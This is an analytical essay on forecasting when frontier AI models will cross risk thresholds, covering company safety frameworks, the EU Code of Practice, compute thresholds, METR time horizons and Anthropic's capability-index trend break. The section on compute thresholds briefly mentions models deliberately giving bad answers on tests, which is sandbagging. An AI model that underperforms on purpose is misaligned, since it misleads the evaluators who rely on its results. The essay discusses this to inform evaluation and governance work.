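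OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, sorts dangers by how well the company understands them. Tracked Categories, such as biological and chemical capabilities, have established thresholds and safeguards. Research Categories cover less understood threats, for which OpenAI is still developing scenarios and tests. The company relies heavily on tests it can run at scale. This helps forecasting because frequent tests give more data points for a trend, but automated tests are also the ones that saturate and are weak evidence of how much a model would actually help an attacker. OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and stated that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

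Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1, comes closest to an alert score. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these call for assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant, before a model reaches the critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) also uses early-warning evaluations and applies safeguards before that point.

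Under the first version of the framework, from 2024, if a model passed an early-warning test before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put further development or deployment on hold, or add measures such as a more precise test. A more precise test is reasonable if the original one was crude. But if the company replaces every test that a model passes, the alerts never lead to any preparation, so the company should decide in advance how many replacements to allow.

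### The forecasting duty in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. One part of it, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced general-purpose models and explicitly requires the companies that sign it to make forecasts.

Each signatory must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that its current model has not reached. Under Measure 1.1, the signatory then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The signatory must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The table above of probabilities by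 month, together with the reasons for each probability, would fit this description.

The duty has two weaknesses. Companies choose their own tiers, so a company could set the next one so far away that the forecast is trivial, or define it so loosely that nobody could show the forecast was wrong. The wording also does not limit how wide the forecast range can be. A range of "between three months and six years" might be honest, but it would not help anyone schedule a safeguard.

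The Code also requires quick evaluations throughout a model's life at trigger points that the company chooses and justifies. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or what tools it has. A company could meet this requirement by testing at every doubling of compute. If a quick test gives a worrying result, the company has to widen its assessment or carry out a full one. Whatever the results, it must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

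Measure 4.1 requires a company to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the test, weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and people getting around the safeguards. In the calculation, later improvements add to the slope, weak elicitation shrinks the gap, and past accuracy sets the margin for error. The Code lets the company choose the size of the margin, but the company has to explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

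If a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, Measure 4.2 also requires it to act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards or restricting the release. Once a model is on the market, signatories must use best efforts to gather information that improves their timeline estimates. In July 2026, the AI Office discussed with signatories how information about real-world use could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

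Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that this access is necessary but not enough, because companies still partly decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose that these are their decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For a forecast, the choices worth disclosing include the proxy, the warning score and the probability assigned to a jump, because changing any of them can move the date by months.

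### Compute thresholds

Governments can avoid most of these difficulties by setting a threshold in training compute. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and applies its strictest rules, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can check this before training starts. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A regulator can check the developer's figure against the hardware, since 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take 29 days to reach the threshold. Nobody has to agree on a benchmark, and deliberately bad answers from the model don't affect the measurement of its training compute.

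Training compute is a weak basis for a threshold because it tracks capability only loosely. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold, produces a model as good as one that once took 10²⁵. Post-training has an even larger effect on some skills, such as solving the hard mathematics problems in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Training compute also leaves out the computing that a model can use while it works on a problem.

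A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that in July 2025 the threshold covered all the leading models. But the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that the strictest rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give companies a fast way to contest the presumption that a model above it is covered, and explore thresholds that take capability into account.

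Raising the threshold would keep the rules focused on the leading models, but it would also exempt models that were at the frontier when the Act passed and are no less capable now. The threshold should rise with the frontier if the concern is a skill that no model has had before. But if the concern is a fixed level of ability, such as enough knowledge to help a novice make a known weapon, it should fall as algorithms improve, because each year it takes less compute to reach that level.

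## Comparing past forecasts with what happened

The margin in a threshold forecast should be based on the errors of earlier forecasts. To measure those errors, the forecaster has to write the prediction down before anyone knows the result, as OpenAI did with its programming forecast for GPT-4. The record should include the version of the test, the tools and number of attempts allowed, and which models count. Companies now keep some of their strongest models private, so a forecast for "the best model" can have different answers depending on whether internal models are included.

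The forecaster should also give an interval, which allows a score that rewards both accuracy and precision:

interval score = width + (2 / α) × distance outside

Lower scores are better. α is the share of results that the forecaster expects to fall outside the interval, so for an 80% interval it is 0.2, and each point by which the result misses the interval adds 10 to the score. Suppose a model scores 85% on a test. An 80% interval of 60 to 80 gets 70, which is 20 for its width plus 50 for missing by five points. An interval of 50 to 90 contains the result and gets 40, its width. An interval of 0 to 100 can never be wrong, but it gets 100. On average, forecasters do best by giving the interval they believe.

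One forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since even with perfect calibration, the outcome falls outside an 80% interval one time in five. Several misses can also count as only one if the same new method raised all the scores.

### Agent benchmarks, forecast in February 2025

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted how well AI agents would score on benchmarks in January 2026. They fitted a straight line relating models' release dates to their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and an S-shaped curve relating those ratings to benchmark scores. When they tested this method on 38 existing models, its typical error was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for a curve that predicted scores directly from release dates. Some of those tests involved predicting only two months ahead, so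 they gave little evidence about a forecast for the following year.

The researchers made separate forecasts for a simple set-up and for the best published one. The set-up greatly affected even a single model's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with the researchers' simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple set-up | January 2026, best set-up | Date of 90% with best set-up (95% interval) |
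|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

The SWE-bench forecast for the best set-up was about 6 points too high, which is a normal error for the method. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 81%.

The Cybench forecast was much too low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that in April 2026 the model succeeded on every attempt at the 35 exercises Anthropic ran. An S-curve through the two forecast points, 66% in January and 90% in December, gives about 75% for April. The model passed 90% eight months before the forecast's central date, at the edge of the 95% interval. Part of the rise may come from better marking, because Anthropic had fixed errors that counted some correct solutions as wrong.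 Anthropic also gave the model only to selected partners, so it would not count for a forecaster who considered only public models.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because nobody had yet put much effort into elicitation on Cybench and most of their data came from models that predated training to reason at length. But raising all the forecasts to correct for this would have made the SWE-bench forecast worse.

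Their third forecast was that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval is so wide that hardly any result would count against the forecast, and a developer couldn't use it to schedule anything.

### METR's time horizons

The 50% time horizon, which METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), expresses ability as an amount of human work. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A curve relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs:

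chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 5 hours and k = 1, the model has an 80% chance on a task that takes a person 75 minutes and a 20% chance on one that takes 20 hours. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for five hours, or that it can do everything a person does in that time.

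On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this a little because recent progress might have been faster.

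Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. From there, the horizon would reach 32 hours by December if it doubled every seven months, or 87 hours if it doubled every three and a half. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours. If that is right, the January median was two doublings too low, and the top of the range was 1.3 doublings too low.

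The measurement behind this revision was very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. A starting point of 5.3 hours would give 14 and 38 hours in December at the same two rates, close to the original range. The interval was wide because METR had few long tasks, had often estimated the human times for them, and had almost run out of tasks the model couldn't do. Cotra relied less on the 12-hour figure than on a count of tasks. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours.

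The conclusion also depends on the success rate chosen. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for 50% success, but on or slightly below the trend for 80%.

Forecasters also disagree about which trend to extend. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR originally found time horizons doubling every 7 months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, while models from 2025 alone gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or about 10-fold growth a year. METR added and removed tasks in the same update, so changes to the test could explain part of the difference.

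Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model moving through the easier range would seem to accelerate even if its underlying ability were improving at a constant rate.

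In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The new tasks improve the measure but make Cotra's forecast harder to score, because it was about the old tasks.

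### The break at Claude Mythos Preview

Cotra forecast a single measure, while Anthropic looked for a break in the trend of a much broader one, its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. The index uses item response theory to combine the results of about 300 models on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic fitted one line to the scores of its best models up to a certain date and another to the scores of those after it. With Claude Mythos Preview included, the later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which of three preceding models marked the break. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview.

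A single jump would produce a range like this even if progress then continued at the old rate. In this made-up example, the index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one new model adds an extra 6 points.

| Months from the break to the new model | Later slope, in points a year | Ratio to the earlier slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 33 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 24 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 21 | 1.4 |

If the rate of progress had doubled at the break, the ratio would be 2 in every row. So a forecaster can learn more from how the ratio changes as new models come out than from its first value.

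Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models and repeating the fit. It also recalculated the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it was new. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a great deal. The choice of benchmarks was still the largest source of uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, so few results helped estimate its position on the index, and its error bars were wide.

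Anthropic picked its three breakpoints by hand, whereas Epoch AI estimates the breakpoint from the data when it tests for acceleration. Epoch AI compares a single line, a line with a break and several kinds of curve. For the line with a break, it uses a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on why progress speeds up, so the company also had to explain the break. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the break to human research done without significant help from the AI models of the time. These interviews are its most direct evidence and the hardest for outsiders to check, because the details are confidential. Anthropic is right to add that Mythos Preview can't have caused a rise that led up to its own creation, but earlier models could have.

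Another argument uses a staff survey in which employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Surveys of this kind are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed one in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little information about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Finally, Anthropic followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people first thought.

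### How far ahead the model was in cybersecurity

Mythos Preview's lead was larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into an index and estimates that the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

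Epoch AI found that some commentators who saw little difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had often compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the April version. Several of the first comparisons also used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, and the gap became clear only when researchers released harder tests.

The index mostly measures the ability to exploit a known weakness. For finding new weaknesses, Epoch AI had to rely on real-world records. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one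 minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. There is therefore good evidence of a jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses, but much weaker evidence of a jump in the ability to find them.

### Whether the faster trend lasted

Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was close to the earlier trend line, which rose by 13.6 points a year. Anthropic placed it 1.0 points above the line, compared with 5.8 points, or about five months of progress, for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was on the line too. Neither model was as strong as Mythos Preview, so they couldn't show whether the best models were improving faster. The next two Mythos models were a better test of this.

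| Model | Date | Anthropic's index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic concluded that progress had jumped once and then continued at its earlier rate. It argued that if AI had been speeding up its own development, each new model should have been further above the line than the last. In September, Anthropic again reported no further acceleration. The estimates rose at only about 7 points a year between April and September, but the intervals are too wide to show a slowdown. Anthropic also recalculates all past scores whenever it updates the index.

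METR reached a different conclusion in November, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Its conclusion differs partly because of unreleased models, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single step.

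METR's interval doesn't exclude a one-off step either. A step of 5.8 points on a line that rises by 13.6 points a year, averaged over the twelve months from October 2025, gives a ratio of about 1.4. METR's central estimate is higher, which favours a lasting acceleration. But outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

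If METR's estimate is right, experts underestimated the acceleration as well. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, may have advanced the state of the art again. METR (2026) judged it substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this judgment mainly on the model's performance on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

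### Evidence from Google and OpenAI

Other companies' data show less acceleration. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organisational investment. But The News International reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on November 29, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Each company chooses the benchmarks for its own index, so the slopes aren't directly comparable.

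In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) questions what the benchmarks measure. Naam used capability index scores to estimate METR time horizons at 80% success, then compared them with the lengths of tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on September 1, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

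The size of the gap depends heavily on the 80% standard. Suppose that the model can't do 15% of real tasks, whatever their length, because it lacks some information or permission. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With k = 1, this shortens the 80% horizon from a quarter of h to a sixteenth, although the model is as capable as before. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's, and Naam's benchmark figures are converted from an index.

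Naam's comparison is still a strong reason for caution when using a benchmark trend to predict the date of real-world effects. A constant gap would only delay the date, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. The same figures suggest Cotra's forecast was too low for benchmark tasks. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is longer than the 24 hours Cotra expected at 50% success, and a model's 50% horizon is always longer than its 80% horizon.

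### A score at the floor

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

The March results could not have predicted this. Suppose the best model had scored 0.5% and its successors' odds of success then grew at a constant rate. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

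| Growth in the odds | Score after eight months |
|---|---|
| Doubling every two months | 7% |
| Doubling every month | 56% |
| Tripling every month | 97% |

All three curves start at the same point, and when every model scores near zero, there is no slope to show which curve they are following. A forecaster in March should have given a very wide interval or looked for progress with a more sensitive measure, such as partial credit or results with hints. The worst choice would have been to read the flat scores as slow progress.

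### Finding the cause of a miss

A forecaster who was wrong needs to know why, because different causes call for different corrections. Compute is the simplest cause to check if the developer discloses it. A trend plotted against release date assumes that compute grows at its usual pace. If compute normally triples each year and a developer instead uses nine times as much as the year before, the model should be about a year ahead of that trend but still fall on a trend plotted against compute. The forecaster can then keep the compute trend and update the dates by which they expect each level of compute.

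To detect a new method, the developer can compare small models trained with the old and new recipes on the same amount of compute. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview fits this case, though Anthropic has not published such a comparison. One discovery justifies raising the forecast once, but making its slope steeper requires evidence that discoveries are arriving more often.

Forecasters can test for the effect of elicitation by giving an old model the new tools. If the old model improves as well, they should shrink the estimated gap to the threshold. The 29-point difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified came entirely from the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize.

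Running old models on the new version of a test likewise separates changes in the test from changes in ability. One of Anthropic's evaluations measures how much an AI model can speed up the training of a small language model. The type of processor had varied between runs, which affected the timings, so in June 2026 Anthropic repeated the test on one fixed type. The average speed-up for Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, from 30.1 to 30.8 times, but the average for Mythos Preview rose from 42.4 to 60.8 times. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 grew from 41% to 98%, although neither model had changed.

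If a sharp rise remains after all these checks, it may be a real jump. The developer can look for it in checkpoints from the same run, using a continuous score and the same set-up throughout. If the checkpoints confirm the jump, the developer should keep the fitted slope unchanged but raise the next forecast's separate probability of another jump.
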